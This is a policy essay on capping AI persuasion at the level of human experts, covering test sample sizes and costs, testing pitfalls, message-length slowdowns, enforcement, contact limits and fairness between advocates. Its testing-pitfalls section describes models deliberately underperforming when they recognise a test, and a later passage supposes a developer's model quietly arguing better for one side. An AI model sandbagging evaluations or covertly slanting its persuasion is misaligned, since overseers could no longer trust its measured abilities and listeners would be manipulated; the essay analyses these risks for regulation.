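*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* reports the tightest margin its data support instead of choosing one. For the slowed-down AI against coached debaters, that margin would be about 1.6 pp. Testers should publish this number so that anyone who favors a stricter margin can apply their own. But a legal decision needs a margin fixed in advance, or the parties will argue for whichever one gives the result they want.

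### How many conversations a test needs

The number of conversations in each group is:

> n = 2σ²(z₁ + z₂)² / m²

Here σ is how much the change in attitude varies between listeners. The value of z₁ depends on how much risk the law accepts of passing a system whose true lead equals the margin, and z₂ on how often a system that exactly matches the experts should pass. With σ = 20, a 5% risk (z₁ = 1.645), an 80% chance (z₂ = 0.842) and a 2 pp margin:

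> n = 2 × 20² × (1.645 + 0.842)² / 2² ≈ 1,240

Halving the margin quadruples the number, to about 4,950. The stricter 95% interval that the European Medicines Agency expects, with a risk of 2.5%, would raise the two figures to about 1,570 and 6,280. *Fimasartan versus perindopril with and without diuretics*, the plan for a trial of blood-pressure drugs, uses the same formula but needs only 107 patients per group. Its margin was more than a third of the variation between patients, whereas 2 pp is a tenth of the assumed variation between listeners.

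The formula assumes that the system is exactly as persuasive as the experts. If the system is actually 1 pp more persuasive, it is only 1 pp below the 2 pp margin, and the test needs 4,950 conversations per group. If it is 1 pp less persuasive than the experts, the test needs only 550 per group. Companies would therefore save money on testing by building agents that are somewhat less persuasive than the law allows.

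Extra conversations can't make up for having too few experts. If experts' abilities vary by 2 pp, as they may have among the tournament winners, the average of a team of 19 would be off by about 0.46 pp just through luck in who joined it. A test with a 1 pp margin allows a total random error of only 0.40 pp, so it would need at least 25 experts, however many conversations each one had.

Testing ten topics separately takes ten times as much work. If a system that matches the experts has an 80% chance of passing on each topic, it has only an 11% chance of passing on all ten. Raising that chance to 80% requires about 2,675 conversations per group on each topic.

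| Test | Conversations per group | Cost | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One topic, m = 2 | 1,240 | £50,000 | 4 |
| One topic, m = 1 | 4,950 | £200,000 | 16 |
| Ten topics, m = 2 | 12,400 | £500,000 | 41 |
| Ten topics, m = 2, 80% chance of passing all | 26,750 | £1.1 million | 88 |
| Ten topics, m = 1 | 49,500 | £2 million | 163 |

These costs are based on canvassers at £140 an hour, 14-minute conversations, and listeners who spend 20 minutes each at £12 an hour. They exclude staff, computing, recruitment fees and the time canvassers spend waiting for a partner. The number of days is based on the optimistic assumption that 19 canvassers each hold 16 conversations in a four-hour daily session.

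The cost is modest for a large AI company, but not for a small firm selling an AI letting agent. Recruiting enough participants may be harder. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited the largest samples that their budget, timetable and the pool of people on Prolific allowed. Even the cheaper ten-topic test at 2 percentage points needs 24,800 conversations across its two groups, more than in their four experiments combined.

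A law could reduce the number of conversations needed by setting a limit of 2 percentage points on the average and a looser limit of 5 percentage points on each topic. About 4,300 conversations per group would then give a system that matches the experts an 80% chance of meeting the limit on all ten topics, and would be more than enough to test the average. The test would cost about £175,000 and take two weeks.

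### Keeping up with new models

Two weeks is a reasonable delay before a release, but three months may not be. The British experiments took seven months and included both Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with human researchers, was using Opus 4.8 by October 2026. Linch complains that it is hard to know how persuasive AI was even three months ago, because published studies lag behind new models.

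Reusing old conversations with human experts would save most of the money, but the comparison is valid only if the experts would persuade today's listeners as well as they persuaded the original ones. Drug regulators call this the constancy assumption and are wary of it. In the British experiments, AI's score seems to have fallen by about 1 percentage point from one experiment to the next, which is half of a 2-point margin.

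Comparing each new version with the previous one is safer because the tester can randomly assign listeners to the two versions. It is also cheap, at about £4 per conversation plus computing. Suppose a company spends roughly £40,000 on 5,000 conversations with the slowed-down AI and 5,000 with its successor, and finds no difference. Combining the uncertainty from this comparison and the earlier test against coached debaters puts the upper limit on the successor's advantage over the debaters at about 1.8 pp, so it passes the 2 pp limit. But the uncertainty grows with each new comparison. Even if all the versions were equally persuasive, a second successor would barely pass and a third would fail, and the company would have to bring the debaters back.

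### How a test can mislead

Careless testing makes it easier for a system to pass. If half the listeners click through without reading, both persuaders' effects halve, and the unrestricted AI's lead over coached debaters shrinks from 4.1 to about 2 pp. The European Medicines Agency warns that sloppy trials make two drugs look more alike than they are, and notes that a placebo group allows a direct check for this. In a persuasion test, the neutral chat is the placebo. If canvassers usually move people 7 pp more than a neutral chat does, but move them only 3 pp more in the test, the tester should discard the result.

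*Weak prompting* can make a tester underestimate a system's persuasive power by more than the whole margin. In experiments on 707 issues, Hackenburg and colleagues found that models moved people by 8.3 percentage points when told only to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.6 points when told to supply facts and evidence. Adding a second model to choose the most promising of at least 12 draft replies raised a small open model, Llama 3.1-8B, from about 6 points to 9, but raised leading companies' models by an average of only 0.6 points. If an outsider rewrites the instructions and the score jumps, the original prompting was weak. To reduce the problem, the tester can pay a separate team to make the system as persuasive as possible within a fixed time. The team has to work on the outcome that the law limits, because the instructions that changed the most minds produced the fewest petition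 signatures.

*The tested version may differ from the one customers use*, even if both have the same name. In the same experiments, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 pp more persuasive than the August 2024 version. The researchers attribute the gap to differences in training after the model's initial build. It was larger than the gain they would expect from using a hundred times as much computing power. A pass at 2 pp in August would not have shown that the March version met the limit. Testers can check for such differences by repeating part of the test on the product that customers use. A pass should apply only to the exact model, instructions and software tested, and any change should require a new comparison.

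*A model may perform below its ability* because it recognises the test or because its safety training gets in the way. On the day OpenAI stopped evaluating persuasion, it began tracking whether models could conceal their capabilities, according to Axios. Interference from safety training is easier to document. Akbulut and colleagues found that their model was least effective on health, where participants rated it more repetitive and less knowledgeable, and they suspect its safeguards were partly responsible. A model may be hiding its ability if it argues well in ordinary use but poorly in the test, or if it improves enormously after a little training in persuasion. Testers can make the test look like ordinary use and train a copy of the model to persuade, but neither method would reliably catch a model that was good at hiding its ability.

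*Human experts with little reason to try* make the test too strict, because they lower the baseline and make a compliant system look too strong. The company being tested will therefore probably be the first to object. Signs of low effort are a baseline below the same group's earlier results or one that falls during a shift. Hackenburg and colleagues looked for such a decline and found none. Paying for results helps, and so does paid preparation. *TasteVal* paid its experts for 4 to 16 hours of reading before they began. It also used the best human attempt at each task as its baseline, which would be a mistake with persuasion, where the best score is mostly luck. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, testers should state how many humans took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. Readers of a persuasion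 test would need the same details.

*Topics picked by the developer* can let a system pass a test it would otherwise fail, since AI's lead over humans was three times as large on some British issues as on others. Akbulut and colleagues found that results in finance, health and public policy did not predict one another, and that people in India responded differently from people in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. A tester can detect the bias by checking whether a random set of topics gives a larger lead than the developer's set. To prevent it, the tester can draw topics from a large bank, such as the 707 British issues, after the developer has finalized the system. An agent with one job needs a bank of realistic examples of that job, such as lease negotiations for the landlord's agent.

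### Who should run the tests

Companies have mostly tested themselves. OpenAI graded its own models under its former persuasion levels, and Google DeepMind's researchers ran the manipulation experiments on their own company's model. A developer knows its system best, but it benefits if weak instructions or favourable topics make the system seem less persuasive. Outside review of a company's report only partly solves this problem. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated AI research and expected the company to revise its report afterwards. Such a review can expose a bad argument, but a reviewer who only reads a persuasion report can't tell how persuasive the system would have been with better instructions.

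An outside body should therefore run the experiment. Staff of the UK AI Security Institute have already run such experiments on a large scale with several companies' models. The company would pay a fee and supply the exact version of the model it plans to sell, while the tester would choose the topics, hire the experts and recruit the listeners. To make both sides try hard, the tester could also pay the experts according to how well they persuade, and the team writing the AI's instructions according to how well the AI does.

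The outside body should also keep the data. A test produces thousands of conversations labeled with how much each listener's views changed, which is what someone would need to train a more persuasive model. The software that improved Llama was trained on 56,283 such conversations. For that reason, and because the conversations often contain personal details, the UK AI Security Institute does not share transcripts with third parties. As a result, outsiders can't check most of the conversations. In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues published 24 example transcripts and the measurements calculated from the rest.

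### Persuading people for a test

Every test deliberately changes some people's minds, and the larger ones would change the minds of tens of thousands. The covert Reddit trial is an example of how not to run one. Hackenburg and colleagues obtained informed consent from participants and approval from an Oxford ethics committee and a board at the UK AI Security Institute. If researchers also had to tell listeners when they were talking to an AI, the test might measure reactions to AI as well as persuasive skill.

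Akbulut and colleagues argue that deliberately causing real harm in an experiment is indefensible. They invented the investment funds, food supplements and charities so that nobody could lose savings or take a harmful supplement. Participants then watched a video explaining the deception and had to complete a quiz on it. Their ethics board was internal to Google DeepMind but had independent academics as chairs. However, results from a test with invented products and small bonuses may be a poor guide to how persuasive an agent would be when a tenant's home is at stake.

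Tests on political topics need an extra precaution, because part of AI's effect on attitudes lasted for months. In the British expert experiments, every persuader pushed listeners the same way on a given issue. A regulator that did this before an election would be campaigning for one side. It could instead argue each side to half the listeners, as Google DeepMind's researchers did by assigning the direction at random. This would roughly cancel the overall shift in opinion, though individual listeners could still change their views.

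The test needs people who can change their minds, even though simulated listeners would remove the ethical problem and most of the cost. Akbulut and colleagues doubt that simulations are realistic enough, and their model used manipulative tactics more often with simulated participants than with real ones. A company could still use simulated listeners before the test to find weak instructions cheaply.

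## Holding a system to the limit, and what the limit leaves out

A company whose agent fails the test has to make it less persuasive. Experimenters have brought AI down to the level of human experts only by making it write less and more slowly. Without limits, the AI averaged 294 words per message and answered in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held it to roughly 51 words per message and 92 seconds per reply, close to what the elite debaters had managed, its 4.1 pp lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The restriction cut its *throughput*, the amount of text a persuader delivers in a given time.

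### Slowing an agent down

The delay was the easy part, because software can hold back a finished message for as long as it likes. Length was harder. When the researchers told the models to write about 51 words, the models complied only loosely, and some kept running over while others fell short. The researchers therefore gave each model a new target every day:

> next target = (D − p × M) / (1 − p)

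Here D is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations already collected. Suppose D is 51 and a model has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of its conversations. Its next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words. If it then averages 50 words until 80% of the conversations are collected, its overall average is 55 and its target drops to 35. A model that overshoots early must write shorter messages later, and the fewer conversations remain, the larger the correction. The slowed-down AI finished with an average of 55 words.

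Matching an average length works better in an experiment than in a law. An agent could send the tenant five two-word replies and then 296 words at the decisive moment, and it would still average 51 words per message. A law would need a maximum for each message, which software can enforce by rejecting any draft that runs over. But the experiment didn't test a fixed maximum, and such a limit might weaken an agent more than an average does.

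The limit also did not cap the length of the conversation. Conversations lasted 6.4 rounds on average with the slowed-down AI and 4.7 with the coached debaters, so the AI wrote about 350 words per conversation and the debaters about 280. The two were equally persuasive, but the AI used a quarter more text.

Writing 51 words in 92 seconds is a human pace for live chat when people can't paste in text. By e-mail, a letting agent can send a 300-word letter she wrote last year, and a 92-second delay makes no difference to a tenant who reads her messages in the evening. A limit for e-mail would have to be based on observing how letting agents write e-mails.

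### Fewer words, fewer claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think AI wins mainly because it fits more facts into a conversation. They used software to measure *claim density*, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes per conversation. Slowing the AI down cut this number from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, claim density on a logarithmic scale accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect (R² = 0.89). On this scale, going from 5 claims to 10 counts as much as going from 20 to 40.

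When the researchers compared humans and unrestricted AI at an equal number of claims, the difference between them shrank to 0.9 pp and was no longer detectable. They also checked whether the AI's lead came from sounding more certain. The AI used fewer intensifiers, such as "completely" and "very", than the humans did, but it also hedged less. Adjusting for these differences did not reduce its lead.

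This is good evidence that volume matters, but it doesn't prove that the claims themselves persuade people, because nobody randomly assigned persuaders to make more or fewer of them. The slowdown changed both message length and delay, and a shorter message has less room for everything, including examples and reassurance. Separating the effects of length and delay would require testing long messages that arrive slowly and short ones that arrive at once. Only the effect of length is useful for an agent that writes e-mails.

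The 89% is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it describes group averages, which usually fit much more closely than individual conversations do. The researchers report an equally close fit among humans alone, but those two experiments included only four groups of humans, and four unrelated points would fit that closely about 6% of the time.

The slowed-down AI doesn't quite fit the pattern either. If the fall from 37 claims to 12 caused its whole loss of 4.2 pp, and persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, it should have beaten the coached debaters, who made 5 claims, by about 3 pp. Instead the two tied, and the top of the confidence interval for the AI's lead was only 1.6 pp. Either the debaters were more persuasive per claim, or the slowdown hurt the AI in some way unrelated to claims. A rule-maker who wants to use this result should therefore copy the restriction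 the researchers tested rather than set a limit of 12 claims.

The slowdown lowered listeners' ratings of the strength of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points out of 100. They also enjoyed the conversation less and felt less understood, by 6 to 7 points each, but the AI seemed 7.5 points more human to them.

How much real knowledge listeners lost is harder to say, because in these experiments their sense of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was also almost unrelated to whether listeners thought the persuader had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Some of the 25 missing claims were presumably false, and listeners were better off without those.

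### Other ways to turn persuasion up or down

A company could also change the model or its instructions. The best evidence of the effects this would have comes from the experiments on 707 political issues, in which Hackenburg and colleagues varied the model's size, training and instructions, and the information it was given about the listener. They also used software to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and its ratings correlated well with those of professional fact-checkers (0.84).

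| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | +2.3 pp | For the March 2025 GPT-4o, 62% of claims accurate, against 78% with other instructions |
| Having a second model pick the most promising draft (open models) | +2.3 pp | 2.2 pp fewer accurate claims |
| Training on 9,000 persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3 pp, not detectable | 4.9 pp more accurate claims |
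| OpenAI's later training of GPT-4o | +3.5 pp | 12.5 pp fewer accurate claims |
| Ten times as much computing power for the initial training | +1.6 pp | More accurate in models with uniform later training, erratic among leading companies' models |
| Information about the listener | +0.4 pp | Not reported |

Larger models are not always more persuasive. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people's views by 11.8 percentage points, while GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, both thought to be much larger, moved them by 10.5 and 9.1. The small Llama model, with a second model choosing among its drafts, was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Regulators often use computing power to decide which models need scrutiny, but it would be a poor way to identify the most persuasive ones.

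A company that needs to lower its model's score could start by changing the model's instructions. Removing the emphasis on facts would lower the score by a couple of points. Models told to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to imitate deep canvassing (listening without judging and trading personal stories), were less persuasive than models given no specific instructions. These reductions are small compared with a lead of 4 to 6 percentage points over experts, and whoever uses the agent can usually reverse them by rewriting a paragraph of the instructions.

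Accuracy is another reason for a company to accept a limit. In these experiments, the changes that made AI more persuasive mostly made it less truthful. The researchers estimated that an AI with the most persuasive combination of settings would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% in the average condition. A listener would hear nearly seven false claims per conversation instead of about one, but also about 16 accurate claims instead of five.

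The falsehoods don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, its claims became slightly less accurate and it became, if anything, less persuasive. The UK AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?* offers a plausible explanation for the false claims: a model that has to keep producing facts eventually runs out of reliable ones and turns to weaker material. If so, a limit on throughput should make an agent more accurate, because it could stop while its facts were still good. Before anyone relied on this, it would be worth knowing whether the slowed-down AI made a smaller share of false claims.

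The trade-off between accuracy and persuasion isn't inevitable, either. In the 2026 experiments, accuracy varied widely between models, and some were more accurate than the human persuaders. A company can presumably train for both together. A rule against false claims would make an agent honest more directly than a cap on its persuasive power.

### Whether a slowdown would keep working

A limit on throughput works only while the AI's advantage comes from throughput. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three reasons why more claims might persuade people. Each claim might add a little, in which case fewer claims will always persuade less. People might take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, and a slowdown would work against that too. Or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular listener cares about. In that case, a slowdown could stop working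 if the AI got better at guessing the right argument, because it could send that argument alone in 20 words.

AI has been bad at such guessing so far, since personal information added less than half a point in the 707-issue experiments, but that could change. An agent that has to wait 92 seconds before replying can use the time to write hundreds of drafts and pick the best, and restrictions on what it sends won't prevent this. The gain from picking the best draft in those experiments would fit within a 2 pp margin for the leading companies' models, but not for the open models.

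The researchers also told the slowed-down AI to provide information, which is the best strategy known for an AI that can write at length. The AI that tied with the debaters was therefore not optimised for brevity. A company whose agent could write only 51 words would look for the best strategy at that length, and would probably find a better one.

An agent might also persuade people by finding them a good deal. Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that the easiest way to get someone to do something is for it to be in their interest, and that AI could become superhumanly good at spotting actions that benefit both sides. The landlord's agent might notice that the tenant has complained twice about the boiler and offer to replace it if she accepts the full 8%. That offer takes one sentence and contains no false claims. If the agent finds such offers for most tenants and human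 letting agents don't, it could be far over the cap, and slowing its typing wouldn't prevent that. Whether a law should restrict this kind of persuasion is a separate question.

There is no evidence that the slowdown limits AI's power to get people to act. The donation experiment had no slowed-down AI, and the petition experiments suggest that claims matter less when the aim is to get people to act. Listeners in the donation study rated AI above the canvassers on all seven fundraising techniques the researchers asked about. The largest gap, 15 points, was for help in planning how and when to give, which AI can provide in short messages.

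A slowdown is therefore a way of meeting the cap, but the slowed-down agent would still have to pass the test.

### Who could enforce it

An outsider can check a limit on message length much more easily than a limit on persuasive strength. An inspector posing as a tenant needs only one conversation, a clock and a word count to see whether a landlord's AI agent is too fast. To see whether it is too persuasive, the inspector would need more than a thousand conversations with the agent and as many with human letting agents.

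Velez and colleagues make a similar point about covert persuasion. A company's secret instructions to its chatbot have to show up in what the chatbot writes, so auditors who keep asking it the same questions could notice when the answers become slanted.

The limit is harder for a model's developer to enforce, because the developer can see how much text the model produces but often not who reads it. A 2,000-word output might be a message to a tenant, or notes that the landlord's software will shorten to two lines. The landlord, or the firm that sells the letting software, knows which messages go to tenants and can add the delay. So can a messaging service, which already decides who may send messages in bulk.

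All of this is harder with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Someone running a copy on their own computer can delete the delay and train the model to be more persuasive. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model further on persuasive arguments and tested its texts on 835 Americans. The extra training increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations. The result shows that a university team can make a small model more persuasive, but not whether the model reached expert level, because participants read texts instead of conversing with the model and the experiment included no human persuaders.

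A rule for closed models wouldn't help for long either, because the best downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones. The experiments in which AI beat the debaters and canvassers ended in May 2026. If persuasiveness follows general ability, models as persuasive as the ones tested are already free to download or soon will be. That assumption is uncertain, because general benchmarks don't measure persuasion and training mattered more than size in the 707-issue experiments.

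The law would therefore have to bind whoever uses the agent, whatever model it runs on. That should work reasonably well for landlords, charities and political campaigns, which have names, addresses and bank accounts and want to avoid fines. Fraudsters and foreign influence operations will ignore it, as they ignore the laws against fraud, so supporters of a cap shouldn't promise that it will restrain anyone but lawful persuaders.

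### Thousands of capped conversations

Even if every agent complied, the cap would limit only the strength of each conversation. How many people an agent wins over also depends on how many it talks to:

> people won over = people contacted × share who reply × share won over per conversation

A campaign might use an agent that is exactly as persuasive as an expert canvasser, with each winning over 5 of every 100 people they talk to. The canvasser has time for 30 conversations in a working day, while the agent holds 5,000 at a time, each as long as the canvasser's.

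| | One expert | Capped AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in a working day | 30 | 150,000 |
| Won over per 100 conversations | 5 | 5 |
| Won over in a day | 1.5 | 7,500 |

The agent is exactly at the limit and has 5,000 times the canvasser's influence. Tightening the cap would hardly help, because an agent held to half the canvasser's strength would still win over 3,750 people a day.

One objection is that a campaign couldn't find 150,000 people a day who want to talk to it. Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that when one campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% replied, and 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. At that reply rate, the agent in the example would have to text almost nine million people a day to get 150,000 replies.

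Suppose instead that the campaign has only a million phone numbers. After texting them all, it has 17,000 replies and has won over 850 people. The agent could hold all those conversations in about an hour, but 29 canvassers could also hold them in four weeks. When listeners are scarce, running thousands of copies in parallel mostly saves wages. Here it would save about £555,000, at the £140 an hour the canvassers earned in the experiments. Many campaigns would not try if they had to pay that much.

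A shortage of listeners also makes the cap more useful than the table suggests. With the audience fixed at 17,000, a campaign can win over more people only by making each conversation more persuasive. An uncapped agent that was 1.9 times as effective as the canvassers would win over about 1,600 people, compared with 850 under the cap.

### How far AI has reached in practice

Three writers argued in 2026 that attention is the main bottleneck for AI persuasion. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the easy part and getting someone's attention the difficult one. Tadepalli thinks persuasion is easier in laboratory studies because the subjects have signed up to listen. Linch, writing for Forethought, gives more weight to an overall impression that AI has had little influence in the world than to the experiments, but admits moderate uncertainty.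 Their conclusion is probably right for political campaigning today, but the figures behind it are weaker than the headlines suggest.

Tadepalli's 1.7% comes from one campaign's own account, reported by CBS News. It counts replies, so it doesn't show how persuasive the chatbot was with those who answered. There is also no matching figure for human texters, who may do no better, since voters who ignore a text usually haven't found out whether a machine wrote it.

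Tadepalli also argues from the election results that if AI persuasion had worked, Republicans should have beaten their polls. They paid for about 90% of at least $187 million in AI-generated advertising, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence, because most of that money bought advertisements rather than conversations, and polls miss for many reasons. An advertisement's effect on a presidential vote is also under a point, which is too small to detect when the polls are off by four.

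The evidence on influence operations is older. Tadepalli cites OpenAI's first report on them, in which none of five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Some of the operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. They had failed to find an audience, so the report can't show how a 2026 model would influence one.

Simon's figures put the cost of AI persuasion, including what a campaign pays to reach people, at $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The estimate comes from Chen and colleagues' *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, which also found campaign videos at least as persuasive as a chatbot. A saving of a quarter to a half is worth having, but it is far smaller than the factor of 5,000 in the table, because AI makes only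 the conversation almost free and campaigns still have to pay to find people to talk to.

Velez and colleagues' field experiment is the strongest of the three kinds of evidence, because it found little effect even though the researchers paid users to have at least ten conversations a week with a persuasive chatbot. They could get the chatbot to raise basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the users had come across the subject, so the team added economic news and suggested topics to the home page, which raised the share to 60%. When the chatbot did bring up basic income, it spent a median of 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open argument.

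Users of the secretly persuasive version were also more likely to find it biased and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Each difference was a little over a tenth of a standard deviation. A company that tried harder to persuade its users would presumably lose more of them.

Few people bring up politics with a chatbot themselves. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, which found that about 0.5% were about elections or voting and 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. Small shares can still matter on a large service. At the same rate, a service that handled 100 million conversations a week would have half a million about elections or voting, and the users in those conversations would already be giving the subject the attention that campaigns find hard to buy.

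The covert Reddit trial supports the same conclusion, since the people AI persuaded there had asked to be argued with. AI seems to persuade well when people are already listening, so a rule-maker can't count on the bottleneck in every setting. The tenant has to deal with the landlord's agent if she wants to keep her flat, so the agent will get a reply close to 100% of the time.

She also differs from the voters because her lease comes up for renewal once a year and somebody will negotiate it, whether a letting agent or an AI. If software takes over 100,000 renewals from human letting agents and negotiates each one exactly as well as they did, tenants as a group face no more persuasion than before. Parallel copies of an AI increase total persuasion only when they hold conversations that nobody would otherwise have had, as copies working for a campaign or a charity might.

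### Limits on contact and volume

The simplest addition to the cap would be a limit on how often an agent may write to one person without getting a reply. Both the recipient and the company that carries the messages can check whether an agent follows this rule. It would also close a gap in the cap, because an agent that stays under the cap in each conversation can exceed it over several.

In the 707-issue study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that around 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. Suppose an agent talks to someone monthly, each conversation adds 8 percentage points, and 40% of the accumulated effect survives each month. After the first conversation, her attitude is 8 points above where it started. The shift grows to 11.2 points after the second conversation and 12.5 after the third, and levels off at about 13.3. An agent limited to 8 points per conversation would therefore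 end up shifting her attitude by two-thirds more than that limit.

This assumes that the fourth conversation works as well as the first, which is doubtful. Her views may have little room left to shift, or she may lose patience. The limited evidence suggests that repeated attempts add less. In the eight-week experiment, the third of users whose habits gave the AI the most openings to persuade them had 1.9 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.8 for the third with the fewest openings, but their attitudes shifted no further. The persuasion in that experiment, though, came in brief asides during conversations about something else. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated full conversations as a question for future research, and a tester could answer it by measuring attitudes after the fifth conversation as well as the first.

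A limit on the total number of conversations would address the factor of 5,000 directly, and for campaigns it matters more than the exact margin on strength. Hackenburg and colleagues point to research suggesting that the number of people who see digital messages varies far more than how persuasive the messages are. The limit would have to cover all of a principal's agents together, because otherwise a campaign could get ten allowances by hiring ten agencies.

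But such a limit has no natural human level. A tester can measure how persuasive an expert is in one conversation, but the number of experts a principal might have hired depends on its budget. A national party could hire 2,000 canvassers, while a local charity could not hire any. A rule-maker could choose a number, as election laws in many countries do for campaign spending, but comparison with human experts would no longer help to choose it.

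A volume limit should probably exclude conversations that the listener starts. Someone who writes to a charity with questions ought to get answers, however many other people have done the same. A limit on total volume would do almost nothing for the tenant, since there is only one lease to negotiate. She would gain more from a limit on how much an agent can contact her, because a human letting agent with 200 flats soon stops writing to a tenant who doesn't answer, and an AI agent has no such reason to stop.

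## Whether fairness between advocates justifies the cap

Campaigns, charities and lobbyists compete for the same listeners, and supporters of a cap could defend it as a way to keep those contests fair. The argument has three steps:

1. Contests of persuasion should turn on the merits of each side's case and the efforts of its people.
2. AI agents much stronger than people make them turn on who has the best system.
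3. A cap at expert strength restores rough parity between the sides.

Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a campaign, lobbying firm or fundraising drive with the most capable AI could beat a rival that had a stronger case or more talented human advocates.

### What decides these contests now

Contests between advocates have never depended only on merit and effort. A campaign that can hire professional canvassers already has an advantage over one that relies on volunteers. Accurate claims also help less than one might hope. In the British expert experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with how much listeners changed their views.

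The first step can still serve as an ideal. The political philosopher John Rawls thought that people with similar gifts and motivation should have roughly the same chance of political office, whatever their class. By that standard, a gifted canvasser's own influence is acceptable, but influence that a campaign buys is suspect. But campaigns also hire gifted canvassers, so the standard gives no reason to treat hired experts' level of persuasive power as fair.

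Effort matters partly because it shows how much support a cause has. When 200 volunteers give up their Saturdays for a cause, their neighbours learn that 200 people care about it. One rich donor with an AI agent could hold as many conversations without any other supporters. A cap on persuasive power can't fix this, because an agent no more persuasive than a human canvasser still needs no volunteers. A limit on the total amount of contact would help more.

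### Who would gain from stronger agents

Hackenburg and colleagues expect that AI more persuasive than human experts could concentrate power among the people who buy it or the companies that develop it. The buyers most likely to gain are large companies, campaigns and states, which already spend heavily on influencing people. Because AI beat professionals as well as amateurs, these buyers could use it to replace their canvassers in text campaigns, not just to assist them. Developers could gain even if every campaign had equal access, because they decide which positions their models argue for.

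The worry about buyers depends on how much better the best system is than an ordinary one. The evidence so far suggests that having a good system matters more than having the best. In the 707-issue experiments, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 2.7 percentage points more persuasive than Grok 3, a gap less than half the size of AI's lead over canvassers in the later British experiments. Salvi and colleagues found no clear difference between leading models. Downloadable models are only months behind the leading ones. A rich campaign can still reach more people, but its advantage in each conversation may be small and short-lived.

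The worry about builders is harder to dismiss. Suppose a parliament is debating whether to make AI companies liable for their models' mistakes. The leading model writes fluent arguments against the law but vague, hedged messages for its supporters, who may never find out. A tester could detect this by measuring how far the model moves listeners in each direction, but only if someone thought to test that issue.

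A cap at the level of human experts would limit the damage. The law's opponents would have an agent no more persuasive than a good canvasser, so the law's supporters could keep up by hiring canvassers. Even professionals would be less persuasive than an uncapped agent. The cap would therefore preserve human experts as a fallback, though an expensive one, for any side that AI companies served badly.

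Hackenburg and colleagues also note that cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with better-funded rivals. A charity that cannot afford canvassers might be able to afford an agent that raises more per conversation than they do. Its rivals can use agents too, but they gain less because they already had skilled advocates.

### What a cap would equalise

The British attitude experiments give a rough idea of how a cap would change these contests. The table uses the random laypeople as stand-ins for volunteers and sets the cap at the canvassers' level, with no margin. It uses GPT-4o and Grok 3 as the two unequal agents.

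| Contest | Gap without a cap | Gap with a cap |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent against canvassers | 5.9 pp | 0 |
| AI agent against volunteers | 8.2 pp | 2.2 pp |
| Canvassers against volunteers | 2.2 pp | 2.2 pp |
| Stronger AI agent against a weaker one | 2.7 pp | 0 |
| Two AI agents of equal strength | 0 | 0 |
| AI agent against nobody | 12.8 pp | 6.9 pp |

The cap removes AI's entire lead over canvassers but leaves volunteers as far behind professionals as ever. Giving the volunteers an equally strong agent would close that gap completely, with or without a cap, so equal access would help them more than a cap would. A government could require AI companies to offer rival campaigns the same model on the same terms, and could pay for small groups to use it.

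Equal access doesn't stop a company from quietly making its model argue better for one side, and it doesn't help groups that choose to argue through people, such as a union that won't replace its members with software. A cap would let such a group compete if its members argued as well as professionals. But if a campaign refused to use telephones, few people would say its rivals were being unfair by phoning voters, so helping these groups is a weak reason to limit everyone else's AI agents.

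Two equally persuasive agents might not cancel each other out. Listeners in the British expert experiments heard only one side of each issue, so subtracting one persuader's effect from another's gives only a guess at the effect of hearing both. Many voters would hear from only one campaign anyway.

The tenant's case is different because she is both the listener and the other party to the deal. If she has no agent, a cap keeps the landlord's agent from being more persuasive than the human letting agent she would otherwise have faced. An equally persuasive agent of her own could press the landlord for a smaller rent increase, but it wouldn't make the messages she reads less persuasive. If the landlord had left the decision to software, her agent might have no human to persuade. She would benefit more from an adviser that read the landlord's messages and checked their claims.

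### Spending limits and free speech

The U.S. Supreme Court has rejected the reasoning that the fairness argument relies on. In the 1970s, Congress barred individuals and groups from spending more than $1,000 per election to support or oppose a particular federal candidate. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Court struck down that limit, though it upheld limits on donations to candidates. It held that restricting some people's speech "in order to enhance the relative voice of others" was wholly foreign to the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In a later opinion, the Court repeated that levelling the playing field is not an acceptable aim for such laws, however desirable it may seem.

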